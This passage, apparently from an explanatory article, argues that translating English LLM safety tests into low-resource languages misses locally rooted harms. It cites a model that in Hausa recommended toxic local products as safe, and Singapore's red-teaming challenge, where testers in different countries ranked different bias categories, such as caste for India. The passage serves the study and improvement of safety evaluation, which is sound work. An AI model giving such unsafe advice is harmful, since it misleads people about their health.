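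Translated tests omit other harms because the English list has no prompt for them. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and concluded that translated English tests do not adequately cover harms rooted in local culture. It cites a model that, in Hausa, recommended toxic local products as safe for people. Translating more English prompts into Hausa probably would not expose this, because the prompt writers would need to know about the products.

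The relevant harm categories also vary by country. Singapore's media regulator, IMDA, asked testers in nine Asian countries which kinds of bias mattered most, and their answers differed. Its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* adds caste to the list for India. A test without a caste category has no cell for caste bias, however many languages it covers.

Gaikwad compares this with pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on people with light skin. The devices later turned out to read dangerously low oxygen as normal nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. More calibration on the original group would not have revealed the problem.

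Developers might instead learn from incidents after release which harms their tests left out, and add those harms to later tests. Gaikwad accepts that this helps, and it may be one reason the failure rates were far below those in a 2023 study of GPT-4. But incident databases draw mostly on English-language news, so developers are less likely to learn of harms to people whom that news rarely covers.

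Prompts written by native speakers can cover subjects missing from an English test, but they make languages harder to compare. If a model fails on 12% of native Hausa prompts and 4% of English ones, the difference could come from the language or from the requests. Translating the Hausa prompts into English would help separate the two. If the model also fails on 12% of the translations, the weakness probably lies in the subject, which the original English test didn't cover.
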